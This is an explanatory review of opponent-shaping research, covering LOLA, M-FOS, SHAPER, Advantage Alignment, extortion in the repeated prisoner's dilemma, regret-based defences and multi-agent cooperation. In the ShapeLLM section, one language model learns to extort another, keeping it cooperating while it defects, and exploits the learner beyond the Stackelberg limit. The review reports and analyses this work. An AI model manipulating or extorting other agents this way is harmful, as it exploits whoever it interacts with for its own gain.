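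The endless regress also disappears, because two M-FOS agents are just two players learning a game. But this brings back the instability of ordinary independent learning, so Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners when trained against them, and reciprocates when trained with another shaper.

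The longer view had a large effect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS scored −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which scored −2.14. M-FOS's score was better than the −1 each player gets when both cooperate. LOLA scored only −1.30 against the same kind of learner, despite having a perfect model of it.

In the simple games, M-FOS had direct access to the learner's probabilities, so it made no assumptions about how the learner learned, but it did need access to the learner's policy. It had to rely on a record of past play only in the Coin Game. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS with two different optimizers and reported the better result for each pairing. One was a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many candidate networks and varies them at random, and the other was PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. M-FOS exploited LOLA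 only when trained with the genetic algorithm, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. With PPO, it scored −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02.

### One memory for play and for learning

In games too complex for five numbers to describe a policy, M-FOS uses two networks. One processes the last episode and produces a short code, which the other takes as an extra input when it plays the next episode. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) simplified this into a method called SHAPER in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*.

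A shaper has to remember two things. "History" is what has happened within the current episode, which the shaper needs to respond to a defection. "Context" is how the learner has changed from episode to episode, which shows how it responds to being steered. SHAPER keeps both in a single recurrent network, which carries an internal summary from each step to the next. The shaper keeps this summary when an episode ends and clears it only when it meets a new learner.

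Khan and colleagues tested the role of context by having the learner stop updating after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. From then on, the shaper can no longer steer the learner and does best by exploiting its fixed policy. SHAPER adapted to the change and scored −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 for a version without context. In matching pennies, wiping the shaper's memory between episodes removed its whole advantage when episodes lasted two rounds but made no difference when they lasted 100, presumably because 100 rounds were enough for the shaper to work out the learner's current habits.

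Their main test turned the prisoner's dilemma into a game of movement on an 8-by-8 grid, where each player could see only part of the board. Players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and when one catches the other with a beam, both receive prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. A player's mixture of coins sets its probability of cooperating, so a player with one cooperate coin and three defect coins has a 25% chance of cooperating. Cooperation therefore requires a series of actions to collect the right coins, rather than a single choice.

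| Pairing | First player's reward per episode | Naive learner's reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER and naive learner | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| Two naive learners | 5.56 | 5.56 |

SHAPER achieved this by controlling what the learner could try. In the first 20 or so episodes, it took nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins, leaving the learner mostly cooperate coins. When the two met, the learner held mostly cooperate coins and received some reward, so its update made it more likely to collect a similar mixture again. By the end, about 60% of the learner's coins were cooperate coins, compared with about 10% for learners trained without a shaper. A shaper can therefore steer a learner by limiting its experience as well as by responding to its moves.

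Khan and colleagues also found problems with the Coin Game as a test. A shaper that has played many times can reach every coin before a beginner does, so the beginner gets no reward to learn from, and the shaper's high score is then little evidence of steering. The board also reveals past actions. If both players and a coin are on the same square, for example, someone has almost certainly just defected. A shaper with no memory scored 5.44, doing as well as SHAPER, which scored 4.63. Success in the Coin Game, the most complex test in the original studies of both LOLA and M-FOS, is therefore weak evidence that a method can steer a learner through long sequences of actions.

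SHAPER's drawback is that it needs a lot of training. Khan and colleagues trained it with evolution strategies, which try many slightly altered copies of a network and move its parameters towards the copies that scored best. In the grid game they used 1,000 copies in each of 1,000 generations, or about a million trials. Each trial lasted 500 episodes and began with an untrained learner. Training took about five days on eight GPUs. Garcia Segura and colleagues later adapted this family of methods to language models, under the name ShapeLLM.

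### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper method by making a different assumption about the other player. LOLA predicts how the learner's parameters will change. Advantage Alignment assumes only that the learner seeks reward and tends to choose actions that it expects to be rewarding. More exactly, the probability of each action is proportional to

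exp(β × expected reward after that action)

where a larger β means that the learner favours the better actions more strongly. The expected reward depends partly on what the shaper will do next. If the shaper treats the learner well after a certain action, that action becomes more valuable to the learner, and the learner will choose it more often.

The shaper should do this for actions that were good for the shaper itself. To measure that, the method uses advantages. A player's advantage at a given step is how much better the step turned out for that player than it could expect from the situation. Writing A1 for the shaper's advantage and A2 for the learner's, Duque and colleagues replace A1 in the policy-gradient update at step t with

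A* = A1(t) + βγ × [sum over earlier steps k of γ^(t−k) × A1(k)] × A2(t)

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to events further in the past. The sum in brackets shows whether the interaction has gone well for the shaper so far. Its sign and the sign of A2 determine what the added term does to the probability of the shaper's action:

| | The step goes well for the learner | The step goes badly for the learner |
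|---|---|---|
| The past went well for the shaper | Action becomes more probable | Action becomes less probable |
| The past went badly for the shaper | Action becomes less probable | Action becomes more probable |

Suppose an action leaves the shaper 0.5 worse off and the learner 1 better off, and that βγ is 0.3. If the shaper's past advantages add up to +2, then A* = −0.5 + 0.3 × 2 × 1 = +0.1, and the shaper becomes more likely to repeat the action. If they add up to −2, A* is −1.1, and the shaper becomes much less likely to repeat it.

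On the usual reading, which Piche and colleagues also give, the shaper helps the other player after doing well and works against it after doing badly. In a two-player dilemma, this mostly amounts to rewarding those who treated the shaper well. But the sum depends only on how well the shaper did, whoever was responsible, so good luck raises it as much as a partner's kindness does.

With more agents, the formula distinguishes less between them. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for any number of agents, which multiplies the shaper's past total by the sum of all the other agents' advantages. If one agent out of seven mistreats the shaper, the added term makes the shaper less inclined to help any of the other six.

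Duque and colleagues argue that LOLA is implicitly a form of Advantage Alignment. But in their proof, they hold the learner's next step fixed when they take the slope in the shaper's parameters, so the proof includes the effect that Foerster and colleagues dropped but omits the one they kept. In the reciprocity example, the proof accounts for the extra 0.04 but not the 0.84 that makes the shaper reciprocate. The two methods may still be closely related, but this proof doesn't establish that.

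The researchers also prove that their added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, a situation where no player can gain by changing its policy alone. According to COLA, LOLA lacks a comparable property and can push players away from stable outcomes. However, constant mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the added term doesn't help players who have already settled there.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues then tested the method on Commons Harvest, a game in which seven agents eat apples from six bushes. An eaten apple grows back only if others remain nearby, so greedy agents soon strip the bushes permanently. Each agent sees only the pixels immediately around it. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent played alongside two greedy agents. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and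 a strong selfish agent scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

The agents' behaviour depended on β, which in practice the researchers choose. At 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate as fast as they could. At 2, agents moved from bush to bush and ate only some of the apples on each. This gave the group the highest return, but greedy outsiders could exploit these agents. The winning agents used a value of 1. Each guarded a bush, fired at anyone who came near it, and ate with moderate restraint.

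### What each method needs

| Method | What it must know about the learner | Cost | Largest setting in which it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Its reward and learning rule, and its parameters or an estimate of them | Second derivatives, with 4,000 games per update when estimated from play | Coin Game, two players |
| M-FOS | Its policy in simple games, and only its past play in larger ones | Many complete runs of the learner's training | 8-by-8 grid game, two players, in tests by Khan and colleagues |
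| SHAPER | Only what it can observe during play | Five days on eight GPUs for the grid game | 8-by-8 grid game, two players |
| Advantage Alignment | Its rewards during training | 24 hours on one GPU for Commons Harvest | Commons Harvest, seven players |

Advantage Alignment handled the largest game with much less computation than SHAPER needed for a smaller one, though the comparison is rough because the games and hardware differ. Piche and colleagues chose Advantage Alignment for training language models because it needs little computation and has worked well in complex games.

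Advantage Alignment takes little compute partly because it has access to the other player's rewards. It needs a record of these rewards to train a second network that predicts them. A laboratory that trains all the agents has this record, but a company whose agent negotiates with a rival's agent normally would not. Duque and colleagues tested the method on a bargaining game in which players usually keep their valuations private, but they made the valuations public because it would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over ordinary learners.

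SHAPER doesn't need the other player's rewards, but it does need many learners to practise on. Khan and colleagues trained it against naive learners and then tested it against new ones of the same kind, so their main results don't show how well it would steer a learner that follows different rules. A shaper also couldn't practise this way on a particular person, or on a partner it will meet only once, unless it had a good simulation of them.

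## What a steering agent can gain from a learner

How much a shaper can gain depends on how well the learner learns. If the learner eventually finds its best reply to whatever the shaper does, the shaper's gain has a limit that can be calculated with simple arithmetic. In an experiment with language models, a shaper exceeded that limit against a learner that had stopped giving its best reply.

### Extortion

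Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can fix the ratio in which the two share the gains from cooperation, whatever the other player does. They count each player's gain from the payoff of mutual defection, which is 1 in the game used here. Extortion with factor χ enforces

shaper's average − 1 = χ × (learner's average − 1)

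With χ = 3, the shaper gains three points for every point the learner gains.

The reciprocity example in the account of LOLA already contains such a strategy. The shaper there answers cooperation with cooperation with probability r, and always answers defection with defection. If the learner cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, the shaper cooperates in a fraction ry. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, their gains over mutual defection are

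shaper: (3 − r)y

learner: (3r − 1)y

The ratio between them, (3 − r)/(3r − 1), doesn't depend on y. At r = 1 the strategy is tit-for-tat and the ratio is 1. At r = 0.6 the ratio is 2.4/0.8 = 3. The learner can't do better by timing its moves differently, because average payoffs in this game depend only on how often each player cooperates. Press and Dyson prove the result for other payoffs too, and show that a longer memory gives the learner no advantage.

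The learner can still change the total gain the two share, and it earns most by always cooperating. Then y = 1, and at r = 0.6 the shaper averages 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 and the learner 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. As a greedier shaper lowers r towards 1/3, χ grows without limit, the shaper's average approaches 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, and the learner's approaches 1. If r falls below 1/3, the learner does better by defecting.

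No other fixed strategy earns more from a player who replies optimally. The learner can always get at least 1 point per round by defecting every time. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3. From there, the learner loses three points for every extra point the shaper gains, and it can lose only two before it would rather defect. The shaper can therefore gain at most 2/3 of a point, which brings its payoff to 3.67. This is the Stackelberg value of the long repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, the economists' term for the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy and letting the other reply to it.

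An extortioner doesn't have to watch the learner. Press and Dyson simulated ten learners that followed their own reward gradients against a fixed strategy with χ = 5, using the more common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. All ten ended up cooperating fully and earned 1.59 points a round, while the extortioner earned 3.94. A player who suspects that the extortioner might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, and hope for better terms. Refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner never changes its strategy.

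A player can use the same mathematics to hold the other player's average payoff at any value between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson point out that the player could make that value depend on an arbitrary feature of the learner's last thousand moves, and so train the learner to show that feature.

People can also give in to extortion by a machine. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that, in laboratory games between people and computer players, extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the games were long enough and people knew their partner was a computer. By the end, more than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

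### Language models steering language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether one language model can steer another through its moves alone. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models by writing the shaper's memory into its prompt. Both players are again copies of Gemma 2 2B. Each trial has five episodes of 20 rounds, and the learner updates its weights after every episode. The shaper sees the last pair of moves and how often each of the four possible outcomes has occurred so far in the trial. It updates its weights only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all five episodes.

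After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average rewards per round. The last column is the Stackelberg value for a long repeated game, calculated from the payoffs.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper | Stackelberg value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 3.67 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
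| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 | 6 |

In the last three games, the shaper did about as well as it could have by committing to a good strategy in advance. In chicken, that strategy is to drive straight. The shaper began swerving much less early in training, and the learner gave way.

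In the stag hunt, both players score 4 if they hunt the stag together. A player who hunts hares scores 3 if the other hunts the stag and 1 if the other also hunts hares. A player who hunts the stag alone scores 0. Naive learners settled on hunting hares in 90% of runs, but the shaper consistently led its partner to hunt the stag.

The bonus in the last game raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The learner's payoffs stayed the same, yet it earned almost three times as much as it would have with another naive learner. So whether shaping helped or hurt the learner depended on how the researchers rewarded the shaper. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. But then the shaper would do better by cooperating even against a defector, so the learner would do best to defect.

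In the first two games, by contrast, the shaper earned more than the Stackelberg value. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the learner 0.10, which means that the learner cooperated in nearly every round and the shaper in about 3%. The learner could have averaged at least 1 by always defecting.

An extortioner with a fixed strategy has to keep rewarding the learner a little, because the learner has time to find its best reply. ShapeLLM's shaper changed its strategy during training. It first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally withdrew most of what was left. By then, the learner probably had little chance to discover that defecting would earn it more reward, because a policy that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test this explanation directly,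 but they saw a similar effect elsewhere. When they listed the two moves in the opposite order in the prompt, both models began by choosing the same move 99% of the time. Some runs did not change until the researchers added a training bonus for trying both moves.

In matching pennies, the shaper learned to predict the learner's choice almost every time, although a learner that chose at random would have broken even. The researchers gave learners in this game a tenth of the usual step size, because at the usual size two naive learners settled into predictable play. The smaller steps may have made the learner slower to escape the shaper's predictions.

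The steering worked on learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper always averaged at least 3.95 in the prisoner's dilemma, but the less cooperative learners needed a longer period of cooperation first. Writing the payoffs as a table in the prompt reduced the shaper's average to 3.50, which is below the extortion limit. The researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings separately for different games and learners because results with the default settings varied widely between random seeds. A shaper that couldn't be tuned to its target might do much worse.

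Extra information alone does not explain the shaper's success. The naive learner with a running count of moves lost every game of chicken once the researchers relabelled its opponent's moves, while the shaper averaged 2.99 against the same opponent. But the naive learner's count restarted with each episode, and it updated after every episode in steps ten times as large as the shaper's, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences made steering possible.

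These results all come from one small model choosing between two single-token moves in two-player games. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that agents that can talk could signal their intentions or negotiate, which might strengthen or weaken the effect. They also tested each shaper on the learner it had trained with, so it is unclear how well a shaper would steer other learners.

### Learning rules that limit the gain

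Game theorists have worked out which learning rules are open to this kind of exploitation. They start from regret, which compares the learner's total reward with that of the best single action:

regret = reward from always playing the best single action against the opponent's actual moves − reward the learner actually got

A no-regret rule guarantees that average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does.

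The learner in matching pennies had a regret of about 1 per round. It lost nearly every time, even though the shaper played heads and tails equally often, so always playing heads would have broken even. A no-regret rule would have prevented this in the long run. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that when one player's gain is the other's loss, a shaper can't average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner. They prove the same for any game in which the learner has only two actions. (They treat each round's move as the action, so the relevant Stackelberg value is that of a single round.)

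With three actions, low regret is no longer enough. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game, in which the shaper picks the row and the shaper's payoff is listed first. The 0.1 here replaces a very small number in their version.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the shaper commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle and the shaper loses 2. If the shaper plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whichever column the learner picks. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

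Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. The shaper plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the other 500. The learner's running totals for its three actions are then:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left until round 550, and the shaper earns nothing. The learner then plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, because Middle's early losses take the rest of the game to make up. The shaper collects 2 points in each of those rounds, for a total of 900, or an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

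The learner finishes with a total of 0. No single action would have earned more, so its regret is also 0, even though the shaper has exploited it for almost half the game. Several popular no-regret methods behave much like this learner, including multiplicative weights, which makes an action more probable the more it would have earned in the past. Deng and colleagues left open the problem of calculating the most a shaper can extract from such learners in general.

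Swap regret is a stricter measure that accounts for this mistake. For each action the learner took, it measures how much more another action would have earned in the same rounds. In the 450 rounds when the learner played Right, Middle would have earned 1 point each time, so the swap regret is 450. A no-swap-regret learner keeps a separate record for each action it plays. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that such a learner would start a new record when it switched to Right and find Middle attractive straight away, so the shaper's plan would fail.

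Deng and colleagues prove that a shaper can't average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner in the long run. Over the rounds in which the learner played Right, the shaper played some mixture of moves, and low swap regret means that Right was close to the best reply to that mixture. The shaper therefore earned about what it would have earned by committing to the mixture, which can't be more than the Stackelberg value. The same reasoning applies to Left and Middle, and so to the whole game.

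*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows the converse, that if a learning rule does not guarantee low swap regret, a shaper can do substantially better than the Stackelberg value in some game.

### What the protection costs

A no-swap-regret learner can still do badly, because in some games the cap on the shaper's payoff still allows the shaper to get much more than the learner. In chicken, a shaper that commits to driving straight gets 3 and the learner gets 1. The learner has no regret because swerving is its best response.

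In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so a learner's regret equals the number of times it cooperated. A no-regret learner therefore has to defect almost always. This makes it immune to extortion, but it also misses the much larger reward for cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner.

Regret treats the opponent's moves as fixed, although the opponent might have made moves that were better for the learner if the learner had cooperated. Hartline notes that the standard model assumes an action has no effect on payoffs in later rounds. A learner could avoid this problem by treating a strategy for a whole episode as one action. It could then learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat, but the cap on the shaper's payoff would rise to 3.67, as in the repeated game, which leaves the learner with about 1.

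Protection also takes time. For a learner with k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline gives these upper limits on regret per round:

ordinary regret: 2 × √(ln k / n)

swap regret: 2 × √(k ln k / n)

With k actions, the guarantee on swap regret needs k times as many rounds to become as strong as the one on ordinary regret. With 100 actions, the limit on ordinary regret falls to 0.1 after about 1,800 rounds, and the limit on swap regret after about 184,000. These are worst-case guarantees, so a learner may do better in practice. But an agent that writes whole sentences chooses among far more than 100 actions, so its swap regret guarantee would need many more rounds.

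A shaper can gain a lot from a learner that has only a little regret left. Hartline gives a game in which the learner loses only a small amount ε by choosing the action that earns the shaper a full point. If ε is 0.01, a learner with a swap regret of 0.01 per round may choose that action every round. The shaper then averages 1 in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0.

Later papers give reasons both for and against wanting this protection. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) finds that requiring no swap regret can lower the learner's reward. In some games, if the other player already uses a no-swap-regret rule, an ordinary no-regret rule does at least as well. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) proves that any rule that does better than a no-swap-regret rule against some opponents does worse against others. Many popular no-regret rules lack this property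 in large classes of games. The two results are compatible because a rule can have this property and still be a poor choice against a particular opponent.

Hartline points out that low swap regret does not guarantee the cap when players have private information or move in sequence. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) proposes a variant, profile swap regret, that restores the cap in a wider class of games. According to *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026), efficient algorithms can minimize this variant, but minimizing full swap regret is computationally intractable in the general setting.

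An agent that bids from a fixed budget may spend it too early or save it for opportunities that never come. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) explains that no such learner can guarantee low regret against every opponent. Agents with budgets therefore need separate methods for preventing manipulation and for learning well.

None of this work shows that a full language model has low swap regret. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) comes closest, proving that training on a swap-regret loss can produce a no-swap-regret procedure in a single attention layer. Language models stack many such layers. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that models which predict their opponents from past play, and reply well to those predictions, will eventually reach a Nash equilibrium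 in an endlessly repeated game. Its experiments pair copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, and tending to reach equilibrium with a similar partner does not limit how much a shaper could gain from a model.

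## Outcomes when several agents shape one another

An extortioner does well because its partner learns but does not shape back. When both players shape each other, they can end up cooperating even though each has a purely selfish reward. *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of the paper's version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1.

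### From extortion to cooperation

Their account starts with a shaper that plays against naive learners and learns to extort them, even if it begins by always defecting. To extort them, the shaper has to return some of their cooperation, because otherwise they have no reason to cooperate. Playing against naive learners therefore leads a shaper away from constant defection.

Two extortioners then push each other towards cooperation. In the earlier example of extortion, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the extortioner returned cooperation 60% of the time and always answered defection with defection. If both players do this, they soon defect in the same round, after which neither cooperates again and each earns 1 per round. But either player could earn an average of 1.8 per round by always cooperating, because the other would cooperate 60% of the time. Each player's reward therefore rises if it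 cooperates more.

In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, shapers that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they trained against each other. This explains why Lu and colleagues' training schedule for M-FOS worked, since it started with naive partners and gradually replaced them with other shapers.

In a mixed population of naive learners and shapers, naive partners move a shaper from defection to extortion, and other shapers move it from extortion to cooperation. Mixed groups reliably learned to cooperate, and constant mutual defection was no longer a Nash equilibrium. Groups of only shapers never escaped mutual defection. A shaper updates its weights only after a long series of episodes, so if all its partners are also shapers, it never observes how its own defection changes what a partner learns.

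LOLA agents learned to cooperate without any naive learners present, an apparent counterexample, but Meulemans and colleagues point out that each agent simulates one, starting from the other agent's current parameters. After a few simulated steps, the simulated learner still plays much like the real agent, so the LOLA agent is in effect training against a naive learner and another shaper together. After many steps, the simulated learner has drifted too far from the real agent, and only the incentive to extort remains. Pairs of LOLA agents that looked many steps ahead earned little. A policy trained with 20 steps of look-ahead extorted a new naive learner, so these agents weren't simply defecting. Looking further ahead therefore doesn't necessarily make shapers more cooperative with each other.

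These results relied on exact formulas for the rewards. Learning from actual play is harder, partly because naive learners usually update on a batch of games at once. In a batch of B games, a single action by the shaper has only about 1/B of the influence on the update, but the update changes the learner's behaviour in all B games. Meulemans and colleagues' training method, COALA-PG, accounts for this by crediting each action with the later rewards from the whole batch. In a mixed group, shapers trained this way extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of partner they had. When the researchers trained the same network with M-FOS's update rule, which gives too much weight to the current episode, the whole group ended up defecting.

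They also tested COALA-PG on CleanUp-lite, a two-player simplification of a game from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. Players earn rewards by picking apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Either player can clean the river, which helps both but leaves the cleaner less time for picking. A player can also zap the other, freezing it for a while. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to zap less and to do more of the cleaning than the COALA-PG agents did. The learners still earned more than they did with partners trained by other methods. In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents playing each other earned more, zapped less, and divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by the other methods. The naive learners in this game did not start from scratch, because they would have learned too slowly.

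### One agent in both roles

Meulemans and colleagues' method needs some agents to be naive. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same agent could be both a naive learner and a shaper. The agent would adapt to its partner quickly within a game through in-context learning, and slowly across games through weight updates.

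Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, which was a random set of the five probabilities that Foerster and colleagues used to describe a policy. Games lasted 100 rounds, and an agent could tell what kind of partner it had only from the partner's moves.

The researchers used two training methods. A2C is a standard policy-gradient method. Their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and then picks each move with a probability proportional to

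network's probability for the move × exp(β × simulated reward after the move)

where β sets how strongly the simulated reward counts. The network then trains on the games that result, so its predictions gradually absorb the better choices.

With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other across ten random seeds. They ended up defecting when the researchers removed the fixed strategies from training. The same happened when the researchers told each agent what it was facing, by giving it either the fixed strategy's exact probabilities or a signal that the partner was another learning agent. An agent with this information doesn't need to work out its partner's strategy during the game. According to Weis and colleagues, it therefore doesn't learn to adapt within a game, so its partner can't influence its behavior that way.

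They tested this explanation by training agents in stages:

| Stage | Result with PPI | Result with A2C |
|---|---|---|
| Train an agent only against random fixed strategies | It learns to find the best reply within a game | Same |
| Freeze this agent and train a new one against it | The new agent extorts it, earning about 0.9 per round | The new agent exploits it, earning about 1.25 per round |
| Train two of these new agents against each other | They move to cooperation | They move towards cooperation, but on some seeds return to defection |

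PPI's 0.9 is less than the 1 per round that mutual cooperation yields, but it still counts as extortion because the new agent got more than its opponent. The A2C agent earned more, but its play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues suspect it had found a complex strategy that worked against that frozen opponent. The staged test therefore supports the explanation better for PPI than for A2C. The researchers attribute the relapses with A2C to unstable training. A2C agents did reach cooperation in the mixed pool, where they kept meeting fixed strategies and so still had a reason to adapt.

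The result may not hold for more capable agents, because the game had a fixed length. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so players have no reason to cooperate in it. If they expect defection in the last round, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to play as if the game had no end, but an agent that could follow this reasoning might not play that way.

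The mechanism also depends on having only two players, because an agent that answers a defection with a defection then punishes only the player who defected. In a larger group, it would usually hurt the others as well.

Weis and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the method could scale to large language models, which already learn in context and train on very varied text. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained on the same game could also learn in context, yet they still fell into mutual defection when they learned independently. Varied partners may therefore be necessary during training on the game.

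### Paying an agent for its influence

In all these experiments, an agent influences its partner only because this increases its own later reward. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) rewarded the influence itself in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each influencing agent's reward was

α × reward from the game + β × influence on the other agents

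where α and β are weights that the researchers chose. To measure agent A's influence on agent B, they compared B's probable next action given what A actually did with B's probable next action averaged over everything A might have done:

influence = sum over B's actions of P(action given A's move) × log [P(action given A's move) / P(action on average)]

Suppose A is equally likely to walk towards some apples or stand still. If A walks, B goes to the apples with probability 0.9, and if A stands still, B goes with probability 0.1. B's average probability of going is 0.5, so when A walks, its influence on B is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If B ignores A, the influence is 0. With several other agents, A's total influence is the sum of its influence on each one.

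This formula measures A's effect on what B does next, not on what B learns, so A is not a shaper in the sense used here. The formula also has no term for whether B benefits.

Jaques and colleagues tested the idea with five agents in two games. Cleanup is the larger game that CleanUp-lite simplifies. Harvest is an apple-picking game much like Commons Harvest, in which greedy picking destroys the supply. In both games, groups with the influence reward collected more in total than groups of standard agents. They also collected more than groups whose agents could see each other's actions but weren't rewarded for influencing them. In Harvest, the standard agents hardly learned at all.

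One Cleanup run shows how influence can help a group. A single agent had the influence reward, and it learned to move only when it was going after an apple and to stand still otherwise. Its movements could influence the other agents because they showed whether there were any apples, which the others couldn't always see.

Jaques and colleagues then gave the agents a separate channel for messages. They argue that a listener that learns only from the game's rewards will ignore messages that don't help it. The agents whose actions were most influenced by messages did tend to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They note that this may depend on the agents meeting repeatedly, since a speaker that misled others would lose its influence over time.

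The argument doesn't cover influence through physical actions. An agent that blocks another's path, for example, changes what the other does without helping it. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may influence each other in uncooperative ways, so cooperation may depend on the game and on how much weight influence gets.

The influence reward doesn't require access to the other agents' policies. In another experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' moves and used these predictions to estimate its influence. These groups also outperformed the standard ones.

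The group totals need careful interpretation. Jaques and colleagues reported the best settings they found and left out any Harvest run in which one agent failed to learn to pick apples. Such a failure leaves more apples for the other agents and makes the group look more cooperative than it is. The influence reward still gave the best results when they weighted the totals by how equally the agents shared the rewards. Training agents directly on the group's reward also raised the total, but in Cleanup, every such solution that scored above 20 left at least one agent with no positive reward of its own.

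### Companies and investors under climate risk

The most complex test of shaping in a larger group is an economic simulation called InvestESG. By default it has five companies and three investors over 100 years. Investors choose which companies to fund, and companies choose how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk. In year t, the probability of a given type of harmful event, such as a drought, is

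starting probability + μt / (1 + λU)

where U is the total that all companies have spent so far, λ is how effective the spending is, and μ sets how fast the risk grows. A company bears the cost of its own spending, but every company benefits from the lower risk.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* found that this simulation, with its default settings, was not a social dilemma. Agents reached similar outcomes even when the researchers rewarded investors almost entirely for companies' environmental scores. In a simplified version, the researchers proved that a dilemma requires an intermediate λ. If the spending achieves too little, it isn't worthwhile even for the group, and if it achieves enough, each company gains by paying for it alone. To create a dilemma in the full simulation, the researchers multiplied λ by 70.

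They then trained agents with Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent more inclined to help others after it has done well. These agents produced more total wealth than agents trained with PPO, including PPO agents with an extra reward for environmental scores. They also spent less on reducing climate risk than any of the PPO groups, but still brought the final risk down to 0.48, the lowest value the simulation allows. The agents spent only when the risk was rising to a critical level, shared the cost, and spread investment more evenly among companies.

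The PPO agents without any environmental reward spent too much, and at erratic times. This is odd for a social dilemma, where one would expect selfish agents to spend too little. The gain from Advantage Alignment therefore seems to come at least partly from better coordination and timing.

Part of the gain may also come from an estimation error. While the agents are improving, the network that predicts their rewards lags behind, so outcomes tend to be better than it predicts. Each agent's record of past success then looks positive on average, so the method favours actions that help the other agents, regardless of what those agents did before. The researchers argue that this early bias keeps agents out of bad equilibria and fades as the predictions catch up.

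While it lasts, the bias works much like training on everyone's summed rewards. But PPO agents trained on summed rewards throughout failed to find the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment kept finding it as the number of agents grew. So either a temporary push towards cooperation works better than a permanent one, or the method's response to past success also matters. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

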